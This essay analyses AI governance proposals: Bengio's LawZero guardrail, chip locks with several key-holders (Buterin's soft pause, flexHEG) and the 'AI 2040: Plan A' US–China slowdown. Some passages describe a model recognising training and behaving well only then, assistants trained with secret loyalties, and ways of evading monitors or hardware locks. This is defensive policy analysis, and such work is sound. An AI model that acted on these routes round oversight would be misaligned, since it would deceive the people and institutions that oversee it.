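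*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compared several guardrails in a simple simulation over 10,000 episodes. One prevented every death when its risk threshold for blocking actions was low, but the agent often died when the threshold was higher. Another used the highest risk estimate from a set of theories, but at some settings it still usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

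LawZero has also tested existing language models by disturbing their internal activity while they processed one sentence, then asking them which sentence had been affected. LawZero reports that the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. It could then behave well only in training, which would make a guardrail's job harder.

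Patriquin (2026) reported in July, in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and it was seeking money from the Canadian government. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero has received $40 million from philanthropists and plans to show its first working products in 2027.

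A guardrail for the strongest agents would cost far more. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. For now, LawZero resembles one laboratory from his network, working in one country without the other laboratories to check it.

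### Rivals that watch each other

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), a simplified version of a book Duettmann wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, proposes "active shields" to stop small groups from causing global destruction without creating a world government that could do the same. The chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes these shields as networks of sensors and defensive machines that detect and stop attacks. Several rival powers would each run part of a shield and watch the other parts. If one power misused its machines, the others would need enough combined force to stop it.

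To protect privacy, the sensors would work like a dog that barks only when a bag contains explosives. Their data would stay encrypted unless it met conditions everyone had agreed on beforehand. The rules for using force would be open source. Any machine that could kill people would carry a recorder, and the public would eventually see the footage, even if it took 20 years.

Bengio's laboratories would trust each other with secrets, while the members of a shield would assume that any of them might cheat. That suspicion works well against visible abuse, such as a drone attack on another member's city, but less well against spying, because the other members would see no sign that one of them had secretly copied the shield's sensor data.

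Building a shield could also start the war it is meant to prevent, because a country that expected its rival to finish first might attack before the shield was ready. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann have "no simple answer" to this problem, and they fear that "an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". They would still try, because they expect governments to build automated surveillance and weapons anyway, with fewer controls. That is a good reason to design better controls now, but it only weakly supports deploying a shield before anyone has solved the first-strike problem.

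### Secrecy and democratic control

Bengio wants the laboratories to answer to democracies, but voters can't judge secret research. *Gaming the Future* describes secret surveillance in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) needed permission from a special court for some of its work, and the court approved almost every request. William Binney, a senior NSA official, developed a prototype called ThinThread that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency dropped it and eventually used a system without those protections.

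Bengio's network would have an advantage over that court because experts from rival laboratories could understand the work and would have reason to look for abuses by another country. They might still keep quiet about a failure that embarrassed the whole network.

The network also doesn't need to keep everything secret. LawZero has published the mathematics of its guardrail, so outsiders can check it for mistakes. Public laboratories could publish their definitions of harm, their thresholds and how often their systems block harmless actions, and hide only the weaknesses attackers could use.

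The definition of harm matters most because it determines which actions the guardrail forbids. Bengio and colleagues say that people must choose it, and that they don't know how to get it right. One of their examples of harm is concentrating economic, computing or political resources in a single actor beyond a set limit. That definition could let a guardrail refuse to help a president seize power, but a president who controlled the definition could remove the example, and the public might not find out if the definition were secret.

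### From defence to attack

An AI that finds flaws in a country's power grid can help engineers repair them or help a foreign army shut the grid down. Bengio's rules would forbid the laboratories from seeking dominance, but he also wants them to work closely with national security agencies to deploy the defences. Those agencies have their own hackers and weapons. Once an agency had the tools, a rule that applied only to the laboratory wouldn't stop the agency from using them to attack.

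Removing the AI's own goals doesn't prevent this either. A general could ask a Scientist AI which of five attacks was most likely to succeed and get an honest answer. Bengio and colleagues also explain how to turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into its next question. According to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused and wants strong governance alongside it.

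If a member country broke the rules, the others could cut it off from their research and shared computers. This would work against a small member but would be a weak threat against a country that supplied most of the computers, such as the United States, which could leave and take them with it.

A guardrail can't stop an attacker whose AI doesn't have one. Bengio and his colleagues think a safe superintelligence that can act may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one. It would be closer to a guardian with overwhelming power than to a Scientist AI, though several countries would each have one. It would also face cases where doing nothing is dangerous. If a computer virus is spreading through hospitals, disconnecting them may kill some patients, but waiting may kill more. The guardrail's rule assumes that refusing is safe, and Bengio and his colleagues say that cases where it isn't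 need separate analysis.

### Whether the laboratories are independent

Several laboratories could check the same action and catch each other's mistakes. Suppose five laboratories each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly refuse 2% of harmless ones. The table shows the results if their mistakes are independent, and if 1% of dangerous actions exploit a blind spot that all five share.

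| Who decides | Dangerous actions approved, independent mistakes | Dangerous actions approved, shared blind spot | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 1.8% | Under 0.01% |
| Any one of the five can refuse | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

If any laboratory can refuse an action, the shared blind spot makes the system about a thousand times worse at stopping dangerous actions, though still better than one laboratory. The system also blocks five times as many harmless actions as one laboratory would. Every member gets a veto over what everyone's assistant may do, which a government could use to block a rival's research. A majority vote avoids both problems but lets through more dangerous actions.

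Laboratories that share their methods and data are likely to share blind spots, just as agents built on one model can fail together. Bengio and colleagues make their safety argument for a single system and leave groups of interacting systems to future work. The laboratories could reduce this risk by exchanging warnings and test results while training their systems on different data with different methods. But sharing less makes it more likely that one laboratory will get far ahead of the others, which Bengio wants them to prevent by sharing their progress.

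## Locks in AI chips with several key-holders

People who want a dangerous AI will leave out the guardrail that a public laboratory offers to everyone. A lock inside the chips would be harder to avoid, because it works whatever software the owner runs. The most capable AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Designers could fit locks to the chips in data centres but not to those in phones and laptops. Anyone who held the only key could switch off most of the world's AI, so the main proposals divide control among several institutions or governments.

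### Buterin's soft pause

Most of Buterin's programme does not rely on an enforcer, but *d/acc: one year later* describes an exception. Critics had told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, leaving too little time to build defences. His first choice of regulation is legal liability, but Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that if he became convinced the world needed something more "muscular", he would choose a global "soft pause" button for industrial-scale hardware.

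The button would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, a 90% cut would return the world's computing power to its level 33 months earlier, and a 99% cut to its level 66 months earlier. AI itself wouldn't go back that far, because researchers would still have the more efficient methods discovered since.

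Each industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run for another week only if it receives digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If any of the three bodies refuses to sign, the machines stop at the end of the week. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that a permission that expires works better than an order to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the machine and could block the order, but can't forge a new permission.

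The signatures wouldn't name any particular machine, so each weekly approval from the three bodies would work in every locked machine in the world. Coinspeaker quotes Buterin as saying there would be "no practical way to authorize one device" without authorising all the others. The machines could also require proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain, so the three bodies couldn't secretly send them to a favoured army. This matters to Buterin because he sees militaries as the main danger and expects governments to exempt their own forces from ordinary safety laws.

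Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, and he expects the nuisance of collecting signatures every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to it. An assistant running on its owner's laptop would therefore keep working during a pause, but assistants running in data centres would stop along with the dangerous projects, even if people were using them to defend themselves.

### Two ways to misuse three keys

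A key-holder is captured if someone else, such as a government, a criminal group or an AI, controls its decisions. A captured key-holder could refuse to sign when the machines should run, or sign when they should stop. Suppose each of the three key-holders has an independent 5% chance of being captured.

If all three key-holders must sign, one captured holder can wrongly halt the machines. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Defeating a justified pause would require capturing all three, which has a 0.05³, or 0.0125%, chance. If two signatures are enough, either kind of misuse requires at least two captured holders, which has a 0.725% chance.

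These figures hold only if the captures are independent. But one government might fund all three bodies, or all three might store their keys with the same faulty software. The last two columns of the table include an assumed 1% chance that a single event captures all three, with each holder's total risk still at 5%.

| Signatures needed to run | Wrongful halt, independent captures | Justified pause defeated, independent captures | Wrongful halt, 1% shared event | Justified pause defeated, 1% shared event |
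|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The shared event makes a defeated pause about 80 times more likely under Buterin's rule. If the three holders were always captured together, every figure in the table would be 5%, and three keys would be no safer than one. Adding more holders doesn't help much. With seven independent holders, four of whom must sign, both risks fall to about 0.02%, but a 1% chance of capturing all seven at once brings them back up to 1%. Choosing holders with different funders, host countries and software helps more.

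Buterin's rule makes a defeated pause very unlikely but allows many wrongful halts. Compared with the two-signature rule, it raises the risk of a wrongful halt by 13.5 percentage points and lowers the risk of a defeated pause by 0.7 points when captures are independent. The increase is 19 times the reduction. If a pause were justified on one occasion in 20, Buterin's rule would be better only if a defeated pause did more than 361 times as much harm as a wrongful halt. A ratio that high is easy to believe if the halt lasts a week and the pause would have prevented human extinction, but it is less obvious if a captured holder can keep the machines off for years.

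If an accident such as a fire destroyed one holder's key, the three-signature rule would stop every locked machine until engineers found a way to replace the key, while the two-signature rule would let the machines keep running.

### A processor that checks rules

A soft pause has only two settings, on and off. Petrie and colleagues want a lock that can also block some uses of a chip while allowing others. They call their design flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, one of the four people who wrote the report on it, came up with the original concept, and ARIA commissioned the report.

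Engineers would seal each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can inspect the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can issue signed statements about what the chip has done and block work that breaks a rule.

Suppose the rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Thousands of chips share the work, so their guarantee processors have to keep a joint count. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a simple running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate tally for every chip that contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The processors can then certify that the total was below the limit without revealing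 how the developer designed the model.

A developer might try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the system could delay large amounts of it by three months. With that delay and a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>.

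The most useful application for personal AI may be what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips and only with its safeguards switched on. People could then use a powerful model without the developer reading their requests, and nobody could remove the safeguards as they can with an open-weight model. A user who found a universal jailbreak could still get past the safeguards.

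The hardware can't detect most catastrophic plans. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can separate good uses from bad only when the computations differ, and a search for software flaws looks the same whether an attacker or a defender runs it. A lock can therefore detect an oversized training run while it is still under way, but the model's own safeguards and the police would have to stop Nielsen's cultist. The key-holders for a soft pause would also need evidence from elsewhere that an AI had become dangerous.

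### Who may change the rules

Rules for AI go out of date quickly, so flexHEG chips would receive new ones through software updates. A guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough authorised parties had signed it, for example six governments out of nine. To stop owners from refusing stricter rules, each chip would need a new licence every few months, specifying the oldest version of the rules it may use. The chip would not need an internet connection, because its owner could deliver the licence by any means.

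Shorter licences put new rules into force sooner but give data centres more work. If licences last three months, a chip may keep using the old rules for up to three months after an update, and for about six weeks on average. That is too slow for an emergency, which is a reason for the weekly signatures in Buterin's scheme.

In an international version, Petrie and colleagues would require signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of all members. Petrie and Aarne add that a complete rewrite could need more signatures than a small adjustment, such as raising a limit within an agreed range, which seems sensible. However, they also allow updates that change who approves future updates. If six of the nine governments could expel the other three, and the same two-thirds rule then applied to the remaining six, four of them could expel two more. Repeated expulsions could leave a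 small group in control without breaking any rule, so changes to the list of signatories should need unanimous or nearly unanimous approval.

Dalrymple originally proposed making some changes permanently impossible. For example, no future update could make chips report on their users. Petrie and colleagues doubt that engineers can do this soon, because they would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" with mathematical precision and write a permanent layer of software with no mistakes. Whoever sets the rules may also be unwilling to give up power.

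A more modest protection is a fallback set of rules, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights". A chip whose licence had expired could still do small jobs or run models that the authorities had permanently approved. A pause could then stop companies from training stronger AI without taking away the assistants people already had. But the authorities couldn't reliably fix a mistake in the fallback rules or withdraw a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

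### Breaking the lock

An owner who physically holds a chip can attack it with drills, lasers and sudden changes in voltage. One defence is to enclose the chip and build a fine mesh of conducting material into the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then erases its secret keys. The device could also destroy the chip with a surge of electricity, or with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Cooling makes the enclosure harder to build, because one modern AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid may have to pass through the walls to carry it away.

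Petrie and Aarne can't estimate what it would cost per chip to break the best enclosures available today, but they think governments can probably do it. The cost matters because a large training run needs a great many chips. If breaking one lock cost $10,000, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion, which is too much for a cult but affordable for a large country.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of independent "security blocks" throughout each chip to make the attack harder. Each block checks the licence separately, so disabling one achieves little. To stop owners from reusing an old licence, the blocks generate new random numbers, called nonces, each time.

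The nonces may conflict with Buterin's plan. If each chip needs a licence that matches its own random number, the issuer can refuse one owner and approve the rest, which is the power Buterin wants to remove. His universal signatures would need a different protection against reuse. For example, each signature could include the week it covers, and the chip could check this against a clock that the owner can't alter.

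If governments only want to check each other's claims, weaker protection may be enough. Inspectors could rely on seals and cameras, like those used to monitor nuclear material, because opening thousands of enclosures without leaving a trace would be hard.

Governments would also worry that the company that makes the lock could hide a backdoor in it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree, so that one dishonest manufacturer can't control the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the last part of the same series, treats this kind of trust between countries as a condition for using the technology.

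### Prototypes and legislation

The hardware is at an early stage. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use, which is far from a complete lock. They estimated that outside engineers could develop a working version for $10–100 million. If the parts were easy to add to existing machines, deployment might take two to four years.

Building the lock into new chips would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old chips to become useless for the most advanced work. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, locked chips would not have replaced the old ones for that work until sometime between about 2029 and 2033. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because chips installed before 2030 may still be in use when AI becomes much more dangerous.

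In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause AI data centres, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would restrict computing power more directly than a chip lock, because it would slow AI development straight away, while a lock does nothing until the key-holders refuse to sign.

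When Sanders called for such a moratorium in December 2025, Buterin said he preferred to build the ability to cut computing power by 90–99% in an emergency, as Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*. He also wanted politicians to distinguish huge data centres from smaller systems. But the ability to cut computing power has to be built before the emergency. If AI became dangerous before locked chips were common, a halt to construction might be one of the few measures available.

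### Chips without locks

Coinlive reports that one critic called the soft pause naive because nobody would enforce it militarily. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult.

Machines that already contain locks stop when their permission expires, so no soldiers are needed to stop them. But Petrie and colleagues accept that a country with its own chip factories could gradually leave the scheme by making unlocked chips again. They expect that preventing secret production would require an international body to monitor the factories and keep a register of powerful chips. That would take an agreement like the US–China treaty in "AI 2040: Plan A", and its members would need a way to put pressure on a country that refused to join.

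A pause also makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose it stops 95% of the world's computing power. The remaining 5% consists of personal devices, machines in countries that never joined, and chips that governments have hidden. If one government has hidden 2% of the original total, it now controls 40% of what is left. It can also use those chips together in one place, while the personal devices belong to millions of people.

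Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to ask when countries would keep such an agreement. In the model, the agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

- A country that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- Developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Winning is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

At these limits, by a rough calculation, cheating is worth almost the same as keeping the agreement. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. A government that thought victory was twice as good as the existing balance would value cheating at 1.35 and have a strong reason to leave. Faster detection would weaken that reason by reducing the government's chance of winning.

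### Efficient models on small machines

Buterin calls the soft pause a temporary measure. He expects that what people can do on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. Petrie and colleagues likewise say their locks could govern only the most advanced AI, because determined people will always find some computing power outside the system.

More efficient training could shorten that period. Buterin criticises SB-1047, a Californian bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train, because the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained an advanced model for about $6 million. He thinks limits on hardware will last better, since the quality of AI has depended largely on computing power through several generations, especially when a new method first appears. That may be true of the strongest models, but an attacker needs only a model that is good enough,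 and cheaper training makes it easier to get one without a data centre.

A lock on training also doesn't affect models that people have already published. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and a pause would leave copies of them running on any unlocked machine with enough memory. A pause could still prevent the next, more dangerous generation from appearing. It would be most valuable if people used the time to install the air filters and repair the software that Buterin's other defences require.

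The exemption for personal devices is therefore likely to come under pressure. When laptops can do what data centres do now, governments will have to either let the lock become ineffective or extend it to everyone's computer. Buterin wants to avoid spy chips and remote off-switches in laptops, and his scheme makes them inconvenient, but a frightened government might accept that.

### Using the lock for political ends

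Under Buterin's scheme, no one can switch off only the machines of a rival country or of a newspaper that criticises the government, because refusing to sign stops every locked machine, including those of the key-holder's friends. A key-holder could still threaten to withhold its signature until the others met some unrelated demand. The threat would be most credible from a key-holder whose backers had few AI machines and so had little to lose. If two signatures out of three were enough to keep the machines running, a second key-holder would also have to refuse.

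Individual licences are more precise and therefore easier to abuse. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of a company that displeased it, and the company's chips would stop working or fall back to the basic rules.

A rule about location could have the same effect. Timing messages between a chip and a trusted "landmark" computer can show that the chip hasn't been smuggled abroad. If a reply comes back within ten milliseconds, the two are at most 1,500 kilometres apart, because no signal travels faster than light. Whoever runs the landmark could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Petrie and colleagues propose making the messages anonymous and letting chips use landmarks in several countries.

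Buterin also objects to plans that let one side control the limits. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept a cap on its machines. Buterin thinks this risks combining the dangers of a race with those of central control, and he prefers the same limits for everyone.

Chips that only verify claims would be much harder to use against people. Petrie and colleagues argue that these chips would give governments no new coercive power, though a government could still punish anyone who refused to share the results. But the chips can't enforce a pause. And since the guarantee processor runs on software, a government that could force updates on owners might use one to add blocking, perhaps during a crisis when few people would object. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect users'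 privacy is probably to build chips that only verify and to leave out forced updates.

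## A US–China agreement on AI development in “AI 2040: Plan A”

Chip locks need an international agreement to stop countries from making unlocked chips. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind "AI 2027", describes one in detail in *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They released the scenario on 9 July 2026 and, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), were still revising it in late September.

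In the scenario, the United States and China ban runaway recursive self-improvement, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends this course but doesn't predict that anyone will take it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when somebody thinks through how to carry them out, so the authors tested theirs by writing it as a story.

They give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it happens, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

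### A slowdown in stages

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its AI computers. The whole world then stops training new models, probably with checks that the computers only run existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that the leading companies publish their algorithms.

In the early 2030s, the two governments limit how capable AI may be and raise the limit together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek compete within it. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit because AI now matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. Kokotajlo thinks people can still control AI at this level, since a human expert can judge whether its work is sound. AIs from several companies monitor each other, and specialists keep trying to defeat the monitoring so that engineers can fix its weaknesses.

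Companies may still make more copies of these AIs, and billions of copies work on alignment. If they fail to solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. Meanwhile, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Governments sell permits for computers and robots and share the income among their citizens.

### Finding the chips

The agreement has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but isn't listed as an author, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order the few firms that design and make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would find existing chips by tracing sales records and looking for data centres, which are hard to hide because some use a whole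 power station's output. These chips would then go to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. Alexander reports that the authors expect to find 98.5% of them this way.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a method that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Devices record the data passing through the network cables, and the operator commits to those records so that nobody can change them later. Inspectors pick some records at random and check them on isolated computers, for example by rerunning the calculation.

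Random checks can catch even rare falsification. If an operator falsifies one record in every thousand and inspectors recheck 5,000 random records, they have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false one. But inspectors can't use these checks to learn anything about a machine with no recording device on its cables.

Kokotajlo says the first hardware for these checks would cost less than $10 billion, and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent assessment, concludes that countries could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing private information.

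Some of this work is worth doing even without a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the government and industry develop verification technology together and build a fully verifiable data centre. But IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, while Plan A would let China catch up.

### Publishing the research

Plan A separates data centres that serve customers from those that develop new models. Customers' conversations can stay private, but the development centres are open to the public. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the scenario's authors, says anyone could buy computing time there and have the same access as a company's researchers. A university group could, for example, test a half-trained model or ask an AI to search the records and write a report.

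The models' weights (their trained parameters) would stay secret so that nobody could remove the safeguards. To prevent theft, “AI 2040: Plan A” proposes limiting all data leaving a development centre to about one megabyte per second. Researchers would bid for this capacity, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left.

At that speed, sending a ten-terabyte model would take less than four months. But a thief would have to hide the model among legitimate data that everyone could inspect. If only 1% of the traffic could carry stolen data unnoticed, the theft would take about 32 years. The limit therefore protects the weights only if people examine the public copy carefully.

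In "AI 2040: Plan A", openness is also meant to prevent secret loyalties. A company could train its assistant to favour a politician or to obey the chief executive during a crisis, and users might never notice. If the company had to publish how it trained the assistant, outsiders could find the evidence. Openness would also make racing less profitable, since rivals would immediately learn about any discovery. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* similarly argues that if companies shared their internal models, each could use the others' coding systems and would have less reason to pay for a better one of its own.

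The drawback is that a secret project could use the published discoveries too. The supplement compares three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can study the research | Share of algorithmic progress likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People inside a secure site, while outsiders get edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people who can't leave or communicate with outsiders | 14% |

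"AI 2040: Plan A" calls these estimates very rough, and its authors say they aren't security experts. They choose full transparency because they worry more about poor regulation than about secret projects. A few officials who relied on company employees for advice could easily approve something dangerous, while thousands of outside researchers might spot the mistake. The authors concede that companies might avoid safety tests if they had to publish embarrassing results, and that leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan.

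### Secret projects

A government could hide chips before the deal begins. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence of cheating, if it started a year early and the United States enforced the plan competently. The 80% range is 0.1–1.4%. One reader points out that the middle estimate equals 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and fears this could be enough to run vast numbers of human-like minds. The author replies that the estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the hidden project later.

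"AI 2040: Plan A" protects against secret projects mainly by letting open projects get more chips every year. A secret project may learn the open projects' methods, but it can't easily get more chips. In the table below, a government hides 1 of the world's 100 units of computing power, and those chips keep working for five years.

| What happens to the declared chips | Declared units after five years | Hidden share of the total |
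|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every year | 3,168 | 0.03% |
| It stays the same | 99 | 1% |
| Countries destroy 90% of it | 9.9 | 9% |

The hidden share matters most if the secret project has to compete with the open ones, for example to build a larger army of robots. If the hidden chips are enough to create a superintelligence that nobody can control, the danger depends more on the absolute amount of computing power and the quality of the algorithms. Alexander says the authors expect a secret project to need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason they want to finish the slowdown by about 2040.

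That estimate would be wrong if somebody discovered a far more efficient kind of AI. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks about a secret project that develops an AI modelled on the brain. The reply is that such sudden improvements seem to have been rare, at least with much less computing power than the leaders have. This is reasonable evidence about human research so far, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when billions of expert-level AIs could be looking for new designs. The estimate therefore depends heavily on governments keeping those AIs away from dangerous research.

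### Undoing the deal

If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. “AI 2040: Plan A” therefore proposes that, in that case, they destroy the data centres built since the deal. Each government could hold a kill switch for the other's new machines. Each could also build its data centres in a third country near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks an attack on an empty data centre there would be less likely to start a world war than one on American or Chinese soil.

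Destroying the new machines would restore the unequal balance of hardware from before the deal. Suppose the United States had five times as much computing power as China before the deal, and the two had equal amounts ten years later. Destroying everything built since would restore the five-to-one US lead. The threat would therefore deter China more than the United States, although China would keep everything it had learned from published American research.

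The reset would also hurt ordinary people. By the late 2030s, most Americans would live partly on a dividend from AI, and after a hundredfold increase in computing power, 99% of it would come from new machines. Destroying them would shut down most people's assistants and perhaps cut off their income. This would give governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but also to overlook cheating by the other side.

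Tom Davidson, who argued with Kokotajlo about Buterin's defences, criticises Plan A for accumulating "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that could be turned to AI research if the rules broke down. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version with fewer chips and looser limits on algorithms might be easier to enforce. But Plan A favours chips because better algorithms would help secret projects more than extra chips in declared data centres would. Fewer chips would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous but make a hidden stock of chips more valuable, as in the table above.

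### Plan S and stricter bans

"AI 2040: Plan A" also describes a Plan S, which would stop the creation of new AI models but let people keep using existing ones. A stricter version would dismantle the factories and suppliers that make AI chips. In comments on the announcement, the AI Futures Project calls Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. A reader who had worked on the scenario's website would prefer either Plan S or a tight limit on chips, which might gain 15–30 years by itself.

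Another reader objects that controlling data centres isn't enough. Researchers who publish freely might find an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, and nobody could take the knowledge back. This reader would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research, as it is to spread some nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo replies that such a ban could help but would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. He would consider it if there were enough political support and a way to limit these harms.

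Another comment raises a problem with the secrecy plan. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about the efficient algorithm, and either could run it secretly. The reader who proposed the ban agrees that this would be very bad, but thinks any delay gives humanity more time.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait too long. An agreement could break down, as the START nuclear treaties did after decades and the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AI, and inspectors can't watch them all. These are good reasons to use a pause well, but they don't show that ten years is the right length. Kokotajlo himself doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without help from AI.

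### If AI improves more slowly than expected

A reader of Astral Codex Ten asks what would happen if AI is an ordinary technology that improves gradually. Strict rules might then delay medicines and other inventions for no good reason. Alexander admits in his essay that if AI brings only a few impressive products in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". Kokotajlo thinks existing models would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet has, so even a complete halt would leave people with many of the benefits.

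The harm from being wrong depends on which rules governments adopt. A ceiling does little harm if no company can reach it, and monitoring adds at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre. Compulsory publication could do more damage, because companies that can't profit from a discovery before rivals copy it may spend less on research, even when the research is harmless. A cautious government could start with the declarations and inspections and require full publication only if AI began to improve dangerously fast.

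### Deterrence without an agreement

Some strategists would rely on threats, much as in nuclear deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. Rivals could hack the project's software or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Supporters of MAIM think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

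MAIM needs no common enforcer, treaty or shared list of rules. Each government decides for itself what counts as an attempt to dominate, so two governments may draw the line in different places and may not know where the other has drawn it. Mistakes could also start a war. If there were a 1% chance each year of a strike based on false information, the chance of at least one over a decade would be almost 10%.

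Plan A keeps a threat like MAIM's in reserve, but it adds inspections and has countries agree in advance which machines each may destroy. This should make mistakes rarer and attacks less deadly. Both threats deter governments, but neither would stop Nielsen's cultist. Plan A also limits what customers can do with AI, while MAIM does nothing about the cultist's AI assistant.

### Whether the two governments would agree

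In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections can't settle how much power each country should have. China might accept Plan A because it would gain access to American research and time to catch up, but those terms could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the terms protected a large American lead, China would see them as an attempt to hold China back. Alexander agrees that a forced tie would benefit China, and sees this as a reason to expect China to sign. He assumes for the sake of the story that American leaders make wise choices, so China's consent gets more scrutiny than America's.

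Two governments that both want to stop may each wait for the other to stop first. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a mathematical model of two rival developers whose progress increases the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop. But each prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, because whoever stops first risks the rival carrying on. An agreement to stop on the same day, with inspectors confirming it, would reduce that risk.

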